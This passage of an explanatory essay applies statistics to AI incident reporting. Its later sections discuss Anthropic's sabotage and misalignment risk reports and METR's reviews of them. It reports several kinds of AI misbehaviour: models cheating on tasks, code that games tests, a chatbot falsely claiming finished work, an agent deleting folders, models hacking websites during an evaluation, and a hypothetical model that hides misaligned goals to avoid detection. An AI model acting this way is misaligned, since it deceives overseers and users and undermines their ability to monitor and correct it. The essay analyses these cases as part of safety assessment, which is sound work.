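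### Why AI databases are poor material for this method

No one seems to have published a capture–recapture estimate of AI incidents. Allmendinger and colleagues have linked records from the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD monitor into 9,001 incidents, 6,129 of which appear only in the OECD monitor. With the linked data, someone could count how many incidents each pair of databases shares and apply the formulas above.

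The result would probably be far too low, because these databases depend mainly on news coverage, as both Richards and colleagues and Mengesha and colleagues point out. An incident that no journalist covers is unlikely to enter any of them. Allmendinger and colleagues used shared article addresses to link records, so some of the overlap is two databases citing the same article. Mediterranean shipwrecks are different because coastguards and rescue ships can observe them directly.

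Different definitions could push the estimate the other way. If only one database includes near misses, few of them will match records in the other, and the analyst may mistake the lack of matches for evidence of many unreported incidents. These errors don't reliably cancel out, so even the direction of the total error may be uncertain.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) collects public disclosures about failures of AI agents, but it is hard to use as a second list. One research site supplies its largest block of sources, and companies with established disclosure programmes are more visible in it. The registry also gives a coordinated malware campaign one record regardless of the number of victims, so the analyst would have to group victims in the other list before matching. According to the paper, the registry's counts don't estimate how common incidents are.

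A better pair of lists would record incidents that came to light in different ways. For harmful advice from a companion chatbot, these might be user complaints and the records of a crisis helpline that asks every caller about chatbots. The analyst would need a lawful way to match people across the lists, and would still have to consider whether people who complain are also more likely to call the helpline. People who never recognised the advice as harmful would be missing from both lists.

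## Comparing groups, products and versions

Some decisions require only a comparison. A regulator may want to know whether one chatbot harms people more often than another, and a company may want to know whether its new model is worse than the old one. An analyst can make these comparisons without knowing the probability that an incident is reported, but needs some limit on how much that probability differs between the groups, products or versions.

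### Comparing reports with other reports

Drug regulators often don't know how many people have taken a drug, so they compare its reports with those for other drugs in the same database. They pay attention to a drug if an unusually large share of its reports are about one side effect. This method, *disproportionality analysis*, works the same way for AI products. If a database contains complaints about two chatbots, for example, analysts can compare the share of each chatbot's complaints that are about false claims to have finished a task.

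| | False claim of a finished task | Other complaints | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |
| Chatbot B | 40 | 1,960 | 2,000 |

The *proportional reporting ratio* compares shares of all reports:

proportional reporting ratio = share of A's reports that name the event ÷ share of other products' reports that name it

Here it is 6% ÷ 2%, or 3. The *reporting odds ratio* compares reports that name the event with those that don't:

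reporting odds ratio = (60 ÷ 940) ÷ (40 ÷ 1,960) = 3.1

To get a 95% interval, the analyst multiplies and divides the odds ratio by e^(1.96 × √(1/60 + 1/940 + 1/40 + 1/1,960)), which is about 1.5. The interval runs from 2.1 to 4.7.

The UK drug regulator uses the proportional ratio and its Dutch counterpart the odds ratio, according to *Privacy preserving data anonymization of spontaneous ADE reporting system dataset*. Thresholds vary a little. *Signal mining of botulinum toxin type A adverse events* requires at least three reports, and either an odds ratio with an interval entirely above 1 or a proportional ratio of at least 2 that passes a test for chance. *Sex- and age-specific musculoskeletal adverse events of isotretinoin* requires five reports. Chatbot A exceeds all these thresholds, so the database contains a *signal*, a pattern strong enough to justify an investigation but not an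 estimate of risk.

The calculation uses no exposure figures. If A's users were ten times as likely to report every kind of problem, all of A's counts would be ten times as high and the proportional ratio would still be 3. But the ratio doesn't show which chatbot makes false claims more often. If A had 10 million conversations and B had 2 million, users would have reported 6 false claims per million conversations with A and 20 per million with B. A has the signal because its users report relatively few other problems.

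Researchers often overlook this limit. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* explains that such ratios can't measure incidence or rank products by risk unless the analyst also has good data on use or background rates. It cites a review of 100 randomly selected studies, many of which overstated causal links or used the ratios to compare the safety of drugs.

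### How publicity and unrelated complaints distort the ratio

Dividing the share of A's complaints that concern a particular problem by the same share for B gives a ratio that doesn't change when users become more willing to report everything. It does change if A's users become more willing to report that problem in particular. Suppose they would normally have sent 20 complaints about unfinished tasks, about 2% of A's total and the same share as for B. If a newspaper story about A triples these complaints to 60, the ratio rises from 1 to almost 3 entirely because of the story.

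Drug safety researchers call this *notoriety bias*. *Proportionate and disproportionate reporting of different infectious complications of disease modifying therapy* identifies possible notoriety bias in reports on natalizumab, a multiple sclerosis drug, after intense coverage of a rare brain infection among patients. An analyst can check for it by recalculating the ratio using only reports that arrived before the coverage.

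Many unrelated complaints can hide a signal. If A raises its price and 2,000 users complain, the 60 false claims fall from 6% to 2% of A's reports and the ratio drops to 1. The analyst can prevent this by excluding complaints about prices and outages, preferably under a rule written before anyone has seen the result.

The choice of comparison products matters just as much. *Disentangling a Thorny Issue* compared the mRNA COVID-19 vaccines with the smallpox vaccine, which was already known to cause myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle. The reporting odds ratio for myocarditis was only 0.12. Anyone who used only this comparison would have found no signal, although the mRNA vaccines cause myocarditis too.

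A single product can also dominate the comparison group. In *Age-stratified safety signal mining of ADHD medications in pediatric populations*, methylphenidate accounted for 51.3% of the reports on the drugs being compared. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis twice, first using all reports on children as the comparison group and then using only those on methylphenidate. AI complaints could easily have the same problem, since one popular chatbot may supply most of the reports.

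### Myocarditis after COVID-19 vaccination

In early 2021, doctors described cases of myocarditis in people who had recently received an mRNA vaccine. By the end of August, VAERS had received 1,991 such reports after 354 million doses. Oster, Shay and colleagues (2022) checked the reports against a case definition in *Myocarditis Cases Reported After mRNA-Based COVID-19 Vaccination in the US*. They accepted 1,626, rejected 208 and lacked the information to judge 157.

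They then compared the number of cases in the week after vaccination with the number expected in any week, which they calculated from insurance claims for hospital patients in 2017–2019. The table shows some of their results per million second doses.

| Group | Pfizer | Moderna | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Males, 16–17 | 105.9 | not authorised | 1.3 |
| Males, 18–24 | 52.4 | 56.3 | 1.8 |
| Males, 25–29 | 17.3 | 24.2 | 1.5 |
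| Females, 18–24 | 4.1 | 6.9 | 0.4 |
| Females, 25–29 | 2.2 | 8.2 | 0.5 |

Among boys aged 16 and 17, the reported rate was 79 times the expected rate. Under-reporting can't explain this excess, because the expected rate counts all hospital cases while VAERS may miss some, so any missing reports would make the true excess larger. Closer attention to vaccinated people could have inflated it, since doctors may have diagnosed cases they would otherwise have missed. But hospitals had admitted 96% of the patients under 30 for whom this information was available, so most cases were not trivial, and it is hard to believe that closer attention alone increased diagnoses 79-fold.

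A low reported rate doesn't rule out an increase in risk. Among men aged 50 to 64, the reported rate was 0.7 per million second doses of the Pfizer vaccine, compared with an expected rate of 0.8. The true rate may have been normal, or VAERS may have missed enough cases to hide an increase.

The signal led to a warning while the size of the risk was still uncertain. *Myocarditis and Pericarditis Following mRNA COVID-19 Vaccination: What Do We Know So Far?* reports that the FDA added the warning to the vaccines' fact sheets. The same review cites an early study that showed no increase among people aged 16 to 24, with a risk ratio of 0.94 and an interval from 0.59 to 1.52. That study combined both sexes, which may have hidden a rise among young men.

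Studies based on medical records, which don't depend on anyone deciding to report, then measured the risk. An Israeli study with vaccinated and control groups of 884,828 people found 3.24 times as much myocarditis after the Pfizer vaccine, with a wide interval of 1.55 to 12.44, according to *mRNA Vaccines Against COVID-19 as Trailblazers for Other Human Infectious Diseases*. It did not separate age groups, so its ratio is much lower than the one for teenage boys in VAERS. A second Israeli study found 54 cases among more than 2.5 million vaccinated people, with the highest risk in young men after the second dose.

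### When the overall comparison of products is backwards

The vaccine reports also show that comparing two products can easily mislead. *Myocarditis and Pericarditis following COVID-19 Vaccination* gives 6.70 reported cases per million doses for Pfizer and 4.98 for Moderna, but in most of the adult groups that Oster and colleagues examined, Moderna had the higher rate after the second dose.

Both results are correct. Pfizer's overall rate was higher because only Pfizer was available to people under 18 during that period, and teenage boys had the highest rates.

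Most of the differences within age groups were small enough to be due to chance, and doctors might have reported cases differently for the two vaccines. Medical records provided better evidence. A Danish study cited in *Myocarditis or Pericarditis Following mRNA COVID-19 Vaccination* found 9.4 cases per 100,000 for Moderna and 1.8 for Pfizer among males aged 12 to 39 in the 28 days after a second dose, and the confidence intervals did not overlap.

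Chatbots also need to be compared separately for each type of user and task. A product popular with teenagers or programmers may have more reported incidents per conversation than its competitor even if it is safer for every type of user.

### Overrepresentation and the β/b result

*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for whether a system harms some groups more than others. It compares each group's share of the reports with its share of the users. If teenagers are 20% of a chatbot's users and send 35% of the reports, they are overrepresented by a factor of 1.75. The test determines whether this factor exceeds a threshold, β.

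To separate greater harm from greater readiness to report, Dai and colleagues use the ratio of reports to incidents, which is the number of reports a group sends divided by the number of incidents it suffers. They don't assume that anyone knows this ratio. They only assume that the group's ratio is at most *b* times the average for all users. The proof is short:

1. A group's share of reports divided by its share of users equals its reports per user divided by the average reports per user.
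2. Reports per user equal incidents per user multiplied by reports per incident.
3. So the overrepresentation equals the group's relative risk multiplied by its ratio of reports to incidents, relative to the average.
4. This last factor is at most b. If the overrepresentation is at least β, the relative risk must be at least β/b.

With β = 1.75 and b = 1.25, teenagers suffer at least 1.75/1.25 = 1.4 times as many incidents per user as the average. This bound holds whether users report 1% of incidents or 50%.

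The ratio of reports to incidents counts false reports as well as true ones. If every group sends the same small number of false reports per user, those reports make the groups look more alike and the test more conservative. If one group sends far more than the others, b has to be larger to allow for the difference.

### Testing while reports arrive

An ordinary significance test assumes that the analyst looks at the data once. Someone who monitors reports looks again every week, and each look is another chance to mistake luck for a pattern. If the chance of a false alarm is 5% at a single look, the chance of at least one is about 19% after ten looks at growing data and 25% after twenty, and it approaches 100% as the looks continue.

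A *sequential test* limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often the analyst checks the data. One of the versions that Dai and colleagues propose works like a series of bets. The analyst starts with an imaginary capital of 1 and bets that each new report will come from the group. If the group's share of reports is no higher than β times its share of users, the capital doesn't grow on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1%.

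For example, if a group has 10% of users and β is 2, the bet is that the group sends more than 20% of reports. With a moderate stake, each report from the group multiplies the capital by 1.4, and each report from anyone else multiplies it by 0.9. If the group's true share of reports is 20%, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 1.4 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1. If its true share is 40%, the capital typically reaches 290 after about 80 reports. The actual method adjusts the stake based on the reports so far.

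The threshold for 29 groups and a 10% chance of wrongly flagging any of them is 290, since 29 ÷ 0.1 = 290. Testing many groups requires few extra reports. In this example, doubling the number of groups would double the threshold, and reaching it would take only about ten more reports.

In its basic form, the test assumes that reports arrive independently. In the example, 17 consecutive reports from one group would raise an alarm, and an organised campaign could send that many in an hour. The analyst has to remove duplicates and campaign reports before testing the rest.

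### Results for vaccines and mortgages

Dai and colleagues ran their tests on VAERS reports of myocarditis in the order they arrived. The betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports with β = 2 (23 March 2021) and after 80 reports with β = 3 (5 April). Two other sequential tests needed between 34 and 111 reports. The betting test flagged boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 to 302 reports, in the first half of May, when the vaccine was just becoming available to those under 16.

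These numbers are small compared with the 1,991 reports that Oster and colleagues later reviewed. But Dai and colleagues already knew which side effect to look for when they ran their tests. In 2021, someone would first have had to notice the early case descriptions.

Overrepresentation also doesn't prove that the vaccine caused the harm, because young men get more myocarditis even without it. Oster and colleagues expected 1.8 cases per million in a week among men aged 18 to 24 without vaccination, compared with 0.8 among men in their forties. A test with a low β might flag young men even if the vaccine were harmless, so the comparison with expected rates is still necessary. The same problem would arise for an AI system if a group already suffered more of the harm without using the system.

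The mortgage study tested whether flagged groups suffer more harm. It used 2019 US data on loan applications to three large lenders, and defined harm as refusing a loan to someone whose debts were low relative to income. The data included no incident reports, so Dai and colleagues simulated three kinds of reporting behaviour among rejected applicants. They divided the applicants into 115 groups by race, sex and age. The table gives the betting test's averages over 100 random orders of the reports.

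| Who reports most | Highest ratio of reports to incidents, relative to average | Reports needed, β = 1.2 | True relative risk of the first flagged group | Reports needed, β = 1.8 | True relative risk of the first flagged group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants with sound finances | 1.4 | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| Everyone equally | 2.3 | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| Applicants with weak finances | 2.7 | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

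The flagged groups had clearly been treated worse than average, even when the wrong people reported most. In the last row, β/b is 1.8/2.7 = 0.67, so the formula does not guarantee that a flagged group has above-average risk, but the first flagged groups had an average relative risk of 1.76. The formula describes the worst case, and the group with the highest relative risk is not usually the one with the most misleading reports.

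A test can still flag groups whose risk is hardly higher than anyone else's. With β = 1.6 and most reports coming from applicants with weak finances, a faster but only approximately valid test raised its first alarm after an average of 271 reports. The groups it flagged had an average relative risk of 1.05.

The test also takes much longer with a cautious threshold. Raising β from 1.2 to 1.8 multiplied the number of reports needed by 11 to 26. Dai and colleagues suggest starting with a low β and rerunning the test with higher ones, which is statistically valid with their method.

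### Comparing a new model version with the old one

The groups in this test can also be batches of a medicine, an example Dai and colleagues give, or versions of an AI model. For model versions, conversations take the place of users, and the test checks whether a version's share of reports exceeds its share of conversations.

The most reliable design is to run both versions at once and assign conversations to them at random. Suppose the new version handles 20% of conversations and receives 35% of the reports. With b = 1.25, the new version's incident rate is at least 1.4 times the average across all conversations. The old version's rate is then at most 0.9 times that average, so the new version's rate is at least about 1.56 times the old version's.

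The new version's share of conversations usually grows during a release, so the analyst has to compare each report with the share on the day of the conversation. The test also loses power as that share grows. A version with 60% of conversations can't be overrepresented by more than a factor of 1/0.6 = 1.67, even if it receives every report. From then on, it is better to compare reports per conversation for the two versions directly, with a limit on how much their ratios of reports to incidents can differ.

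Randomly assigning users to versions ensures that both versions have the same kinds of users and the same news coverage. If users choose for themselves, the people who switch first are probably more skilled and more curious. Not telling users which version they have also helps, since people who know they are trying something new may look harder for faults. But if the new version's deceptions are more convincing, users will report them less often, and even a perfect experiment can't correct for that.

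When a company replaces a version all at once, it can only compare reports from before and after the switch. The trend rule for reports then applies, which requires that the mix of users and tasks, the reporting channel, the screening of reports and the amount of publicity all stay the same or change by a known factor. A release tends to disturb several of these, because it attracts new users and press coverage and often comes with a redesigned interface.

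Moving the report button can be enough to make a safer version of a model look more dangerous. Suppose the old version caused 4,000 incidents a month and users reported 5% of them, or 200. The new version causes 3,600 with the same number of conversations, but the company has moved the button from a menu to a place under every answer, and users now report 10%, or 360. Reports have risen by 80% even though incidents have fallen by 10%.

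The company could have avoided this by changing the button a few weeks before or after the release. It could also have shown the new button to a random half of the old version's users. If that half sent twice as many valid reports as the other, the analyst would know to halve the later count.

Disproportionality ratios partly correct for changes in the reporting button, since a button that doubles every kind of report leaves each kind's share unchanged. But a button that is easier to use probably increases trivial complaints by a larger proportion than serious ones. Serious incidents would then make up a smaller share of reports, and the new version would look safer even if it were no safer.

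### Defending a value of b

Since the relative risk is at least β/b, the finding that a group suffers more than average disappears when b reaches β. An analyst should publish this breaking point along with the result. For the teenagers with β = 1.75, suppose the average user sends four reports per 100 incidents:

| b | Teenagers' reports per 100 incidents, at most | Relative risk, at least |
|---|---|---|
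| 1 | 4 | 1.75 |
| 1.25 | 5 | 1.40 |
| 1.5 | 6 | 1.17 |
| 1.75 | 7 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.88 |

Readers can then judge whether teenagers might send seven reports per 100 incidents when the average is four. This is plausible, since reporting rates for similar street problems differed by a factor of up to three between parts of a city, and capture rates for anaphylaxis after vaccination ranged from 13% to 76%. These figures compare extremes, whereas b compares a group with the average, so the corresponding b would be somewhat smaller. Even so, a b of 1.25 for users of different ages or languages needs supporting evidence.

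An earlier random audit could provide that evidence. If it found 50 incidents among teenagers and 50 among an equally large sample of adults, the company could estimate the total incidents in each group and divide the group's reports by that total to get its reporting rate. Chance would leave the ratio of the two rates uncertain by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, which is more than the 25% allowance in the example. The audit also measures relative risk directly for its own period, so estimating b from it is useful only for later months, and only if reporting habits haven't changed.

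The allowance for differences in reporting should also depend on how many groups the analyst tests. In the mortgage simulation where all rejected applicants were equally likely to report, 95% of groups had a ratio of reports to incidents no higher than 1.5 times the average, but the highest was 2.3 times. An analyst who tests one group chosen in advance might reasonably use 1.5. An analyst who searches 115 groups for the most overrepresented one is more likely to find an outlier and should use a value closer to 2.3.

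Dai and colleagues recommend first deciding what relative risk would be unacceptable, then making an assumption about reporting (b), and calculating β from both. If a relative risk of 1.2 is unacceptable and b is 1.5, β should be 1.8. Fixing b before the reports arrive also removes the temptation to choose a value just low enough to preserve the finding.

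## Putting reports, or their absence, into a risk estimate

If a decision requires an absolute incident rate but nobody has measured the reporting probability, an analyst can still calculate a range from the lowest and highest plausible probabilities. Suppose staff have verified 50 reported incidents in 100 million uses of a chatbot, and that between 0.1% and 10% of incidents are reported. At 10% there were 500 incidents, and at 0.1% there were 50,000, so the incident rate is between 5 and 500 per million uses.

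These bounds ignore random variation in the count. For a count of 50, the 95% confidence interval for the expected count is about 37 to 66. Combining 37 with the highest reporting probability and 66 with the lowest widens the range to between 3.7 and 660 per million. Almost all of the width still comes from uncertainty about the reporting probability.

Even a range this wide can be enough to make a decision. A company that would withdraw a feature at 1 incident per million uses should withdraw this one, because the whole range is above that level. If the company would act only at 100 per million, the decision depends on whether the reporting probability is above or below 0.5%, so it should try to find out which.

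### A Bayesian version

Bounds don't show which values inside them are more likely. A Bayesian model does, but the analyst has to supply more assumptions:

1. The number of verified reports follows a Poisson distribution whose mean is uses × incident rate × reporting probability.
2. The reporting probability has a prior, which is a distribution of plausible values chosen before seeing the count. Here it is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, centred on 1%, with 95% of its weight between 0.1% and 10%.
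3. The incident rate also has a prior. To begin with, it favours no order of magnitude over any other.

With 50 verified incidents in 100 million uses, the median estimate is about 50 incidents per million uses. The table compares the 95% interval for this estimate with the results of collecting more reports and learning more about how users report.

| Verified incidents | Uses | Reporting probability, 95% range | Incident rate per million, 95% interval |
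|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 million | 0.1% to 10% | 4.9 to 505 |
| 5,000 | 10 billion | 0.1% to 10% | 5.0 to 500 |
| 50 | 100 million | 0.5% to 2% | 24 to 105 |

Collecting a hundred times as many reports hardly changes the interval, but better information about the reporting probability, for example from a random audit, narrows it a great deal even with no new reports.

A company setting aside money for compensation should use the mean of the first distribution rather than the median. The mean is about 100 per million, twice the median, because the highest plausible rates are so far above the rest. It implies 10,000 incidents instead of 5,000.

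The choice of prior can also change the estimate by a large factor. Suppose two analysts agree that the reporting probability is between 0.1% and 10%. One treats every value in that range as equally likely, which puts half the probability above 5% and gives a median incident rate of about 10 per million. The other treats 0.1% to 1% as being as likely as 1% to 10%, and gets a median of 50 per million.

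Information about the incident rate also changes the estimated reporting probability. Suppose pre-launch tests suggested a rate of 10 per million, give or take a factor of ten. Adding this to the original model lowers the median estimate of the incident rate to about 22 per million, with an interval of roughly 4 to 115. It also raises the median reporting probability from 1% to 2.2%, even though the tests didn't measure reporting. If the tests missed the most common failures, both changes are mistakes, and more reports won't correct them. An analyst should therefore publish the results under several priors.

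### From minor incidents to catastrophic ones

Severe incidents may be too rare to count, so one approach is to estimate their frequency from minor ones. Workplace safety specialists have argued about this for decades. Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, published the best-known ratio in *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931). For each accident with a major injury, he counted 29 with minor injuries and 300 with none. In 1969 Frank Bird analysed about 1.75 million accident reports from 297 companies and found 10 minor injuries for each serious one.

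Heinrich's ratio predicts about 170 major incidents for 5,000 minor ones, and Bird's predicts 500. The ratios depend on the type of work, on what counts as minor and on how many minor accidents people report. If a factory persuades its staff to report every bruise, the ratio of minor to major injuries rises even though the factory is no safer. Critics also point out that nobody can check Heinrich's original records.

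Heinrich's defenders care less about the exact ratio than about the idea that minor and major accidents have the same causes. This is sometimes true. A worker who slips on an oily floor may get a bruise or a fatal head injury, and cleaning the floor prevents both. But the causes can also be quite different, and preventing falls and cuts does little to prevent an explosion. In 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people, and an independent panel found that BP had wrongly taken its improving injury rate as a sign that its industrial processes were safe.

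AI incidents can also have shared or separate causes. Suppose a coding agent deletes the wrong folder 2,000 times a year, and one folder in 1,000 contains something irreplaceable. If the agent is equally likely to make the mistake in any folder, it will cause about two severe losses a year. An analyst can test this estimate by checking a sample of folders and comparing the predicted number of severe losses with the actual number.

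The same 2,000 deletions are very weak evidence of whether a model would deliberately sabotage safety research. A confirmation prompt might halve the accidental deletions without changing the risk of sabotage. To extrapolate from one to the other, an analyst would need evidence that they share a cause, and that products or periods with more of the minor incidents also have more of the severe ones. The analyst can't check the second condition for a catastrophe that has never happened. At best, the analyst can test whether trivial incidents predict moderately serious ones.

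Minor misbehaviour is still worth counting. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which examined a risk assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, METR recommended tracking how often "precursor behaviours" occur over time. It had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated on its tasks, compared with 5 for the previous version, although the test set-ups and the checks for cheating differed. METR regarded such failures as weak evidence of misaligned goals. It didn't convert them into a probability of catastrophe, and there is no known ratio for doing so.

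### When nobody has reported anything

An absence of reports also limits the incident rate, if the reporting probability is known. When the expected number of reports is m, the chance of receiving none is e^(−m). This falls to 5% when m is about 3, so a higher expected number would make complete silence surprising. Since m is uses × incident rate × reporting probability, the 95% upper bound is:

highest plausible incident rate = 3 ÷ (uses × reporting probability)

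Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. The table applies it to 100 million uses without a report.

| Reporting probability | Upper bound per million uses | Incidents that could have occurred |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.03 | 3 |
| 10% | 0.3 | 30 |
| 1% | 3 | 300 |
| 0.1% | 30 | 3,000 |
| 0.001% | 3,000 | 300,000 |
| 0% | no bound | any number |

An analyst who treats an absence of reports as proof that there were few or no incidents is using the first row. If the reporting probability could be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%, the cautious bound is 30 per million.

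The last row applies to behaviour so well concealed that nobody notices it. Receiving no reports is then equally likely whether the behaviour never happens or happens a million times.

Even a modest chance of such concealment can remove the bound. Suppose an analyst is 90% sure that the reporting probability is 1%, but thinks there is a 10% chance that it is zero. The probability of seeing no reports is then at least 10%, whatever the incident rate and however many uses there are, so it never falls to the 5% needed for a 95% bound.

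The number of uses can also be misleading. If only one conversation in 100,000 gives a model an opportunity to do the harm in question, 100 million conversations contain 1,000 opportunities. If each incident has a 1% chance of being reported, having no reports shows only that the model takes fewer than about 30% of those opportunities. Even a large amount of ordinary use is therefore weak evidence of how a model would behave in a rare, high-stakes situation.

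### What silence does to a suspicion

For a hidden disposition, such as a tendency to pursue goals its developers didn't intend, the question is often whether the model has it at all. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is bad in this sense. A bad model would have produced at least one report by now with probability 0.3, and a good model would have produced none. Bayes' rule gives:

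suspicion after silence = (0.1 × 0.7) ÷ (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 1) = 7.2%

The absence of reports has lowered the estimated probability that the model is bad from 10% by less than three percentage points. If a bad model had a 0.9 probability of leading to a report, the estimate would fall to 1.1%, and at 0.99 it would fall to 0.1%. If a bad model would never lead to a report, the estimate would stay at 10%.

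The chance of at least one report depends on how often a bad model misbehaves. If each incident independently has a 30% chance of being reported, the chance of discovering a bad model is 30% if it causes one incident and 97% if it causes ten. If a bad model would have caused ten incidents by now, the absence of reports would lower the probability that the model is bad to 0.3%. The absence of reports is therefore good evidence that a model doesn't misbehave often and visibly, but it does little to rule out a model that would misbehave once.

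More months without reports don't necessarily lower the risk estimate further. If a bad model had an independent 30% chance of being discovered each month, three months without reports would lower the probability that the model is bad from 10% to 3.7%. But perhaps 30% of bad models misbehave obviously enough to be discovered in the first month, while the other 70% are never discovered. The probability would then be 7.2% after one month and still 7.2% after three years.

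A report, by contrast, can raise the suspicion sharply. If a good model had a 3% chance of leading to a convincing false report, and a bad one a 30% chance of leading to a report, the first report would raise the probability that the model is bad from 10% to about 53%. Verifying that report would be a much better use of time than waiting for another month without reports.

### Anthropic's argument from missing warning signs

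Anthropic has used this kind of reasoning in a series of public risk reports. The reports assess the risk that a model might act on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe, for example by manipulating safety research. In the first, a pilot on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) called this "sabotage risk" and judged it very low but not completely negligible. The company gave no figure because its staff did not understand the possible routes to catastrophe well enough to agree on one.

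The evidence included reports from employees. Staff regularly flag surprising behaviour with the thumbs-down button or in internal chat channels, and are especially inclined to do so in their first days with a new model. Anthropic expected this everyday use to be one of the main ways it would discover an attempt at sabotage. If employees report less as they get used to a model, a first week without reports lowers the suspicion of sabotage more than a later week without reports and with the same amount of use.

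Anthropic also hears from outside users through ratings, emails and social media. It expected to learn about "a significant fraction" of highly consequential incidents from the people affected. That could mean 30%, in which case hearing nothing about a single incident would be unremarkable, or 95%, in which case it would be strong evidence that the incident never happened. The estimate also covers only incidents that an affected person notices, so it doesn't apply to successful deception.

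The argument from silence is clearest in Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026:

1. People had used earlier models, including Claude Opus 4.5, so widely and for such important work that a model consistently pursuing misaligned goals would probably have produced warning signs.
2. Anthropic had seen no such signs.
3. Its training methods therefore tend to produce models without such goals.
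4. Opus 4.6 resembled Opus 4.5 closely enough for the conclusion to apply to it as well.

The first step is most convincing for goals that influence a model in many different situations, because people would have many chances to notice them. Anthropic accepts that its case is weaker for a model that becomes dangerous only in particular contexts. It also says that a model might decide it can't risk being caught and do nothing noticeable for months, so good behaviour would not be sufficient evidence of safety. The company thinks it very unlikely that its models had reached this point without earlier failures that would have revealed the danger. That judgement rests partly on tests of how well the models can deceive. Evidence from outside the reports is essential here, because a lack of reports can't show that a model is unable to avoid detection.

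Step four weakens the evidence further. Suppose a lack of reports has lowered the probability that the old model has the suspected problem from 10% to 1.1%. If there is an 80% chance that the new model is like the old one in this respect, and the probability otherwise returns to 10%, the probability for the new model is 2.9%. If the chance of similarity is only 50%, it is 5.5%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how quickly the old model's record becomes less reassuring as the new model becomes less likely to resemble it.

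Anthropic made a similar adjustment two months later. The gap in ability between Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 was larger than the gaps between earlier releases, so Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) gave the argument from previous models "less overall weight". The update rated the risk as very low, but higher than before. Only a small set of outside customers had access to Mythos Preview, which meant that far fewer people could have reported a problem with it than with a public model.

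Anthropic also uses the reports it receives to check its testing, by comparing problems that appear after release with those it found beforehand. For example, both testers and users saw Claude Sonnet 3.7 sometimes write code that passed particular tests without solving the underlying problem. Anthropic says that the less serious faults found in use had generally shown up in testing too. This is reasonable evidence that the tests cover visible faults, but weaker evidence about hidden ones, because testers and users might both miss them.

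### The August 2026 report

By August, Anthropic had raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that in the new report Anthropic also set out its reasoning more formally for misalignment than for other dangers.

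The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes the main calculation. Anthropic divides misalignment into what it knows about, unknown misalignment that appears in most situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in some. For each kind:

risk = probability that it exists × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

The multiplication is correct only if the last factor, the share of harm that safeguards fail to prevent, is estimated for cases where misalignment exists and nobody has found it. Thezvi objects to Anthropic's claim that safeguards would be somewhat likely to limit the harm from unknown, widespread misalignment. He argues that if the misalignment had escaped detection, the safeguards would probably not have stopped it either. Suppose the probability that such misalignment exists is 1%, and safeguards normally fail to prevent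 10% of harm. Multiplying these gives 0.1%. But if safeguards fail to prevent 80% of the harm from undetected misalignment, the correct result is 0.8%.

His other objection is about the absence of reports. Anthropic relied partly on expecting to notice if its models behaved very badly. But according to thezvi, it discovered three incidents in which models hacked real websites during an evaluation only when it reviewed its old records, after a similar problem at OpenAI. Before the review, an analyst could have counted that evaluation as free of incidents.

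Unlike an absence of reports, the review provided both a numerator and a denominator for an incident rate. Thezvi says the models had unintended internet access 141,006 times. If each of these was a separate run and the review found every incident, the rate was about 21 per million runs, with a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 62.

The three incidents also give a little information about the chance of discovery. If nobody had noticed any of them before a special search found them, the chance that such an incident comes to light without one is probably below 63%, the 95% upper bound for zero out of three. This figure doesn't apply to public use, because the incidents occurred in tests, where no customer was present to complain. But Anthropic could use the same method to estimate the chance of discovery from incidents it finds by other means, instead of relying on a general expectation that someone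 would notice.

Anthropic believed that its arguments supported a rating of "very low" but chose "low" because of increased uncertainty. Thezvi agreed with that decision. Raising the risk rating is right when incidents turn up in a period that had seemed quiet, because they make a lack of reports weaker evidence that nothing went wrong in every similar period. How far to raise it is harder to judge without an estimate of how likely incidents are to be discovered.

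### METR's verdict on the evidence

METR has reviewed several of these assessments and had access to some unpublished information. It agreed in *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that the risk from Opus 4 was very low. But it advised Anthropic to put more effort into gathering and documenting incidents and sharing them with reviewers, which would make claims about "not finding any concerning incidents" more convincing. A record of minor incidents would show that people report what they see and give reviewers something to check.

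METR also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the risk report or the documents behind it. Anthropic replied that it had received no reports of violations of its safety policy related to sabotage risk. How much weight to give this absence of reports depends on how likely an employee with a serious concern would have been to use the official channel. METR tried to check some of Anthropic's other answers by interviewing staff privately, but had completed only one interview when it published. METR found no substantial inconsistencies.

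For Opus 4.6, METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It added that it would have been less confident had the model not already been in public use for weeks "without major incidents or dramatic new capability demonstrations". The reviewers therefore also treated the absence of known incidents as evidence. A few weeks of public use can provide decent evidence against frequent and obvious failures, but METR did not estimate how likely it was that a major incident would have become known in that time.

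METR was less willing than Anthropic to rely on the absence of reported problems with Opus 4.5. It thought the changes in scale and training might be too large for Opus 4.5's behaviour to support strong conclusions about the new model. It also knew of some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, and took this as a sign that other problems might remain undetected. METR also noted that Anthropic never said how much misaligned behaviour, or what kind, would count as evidence of dangerous goals, which makes it hard to say what the absence of warning signs rules out.

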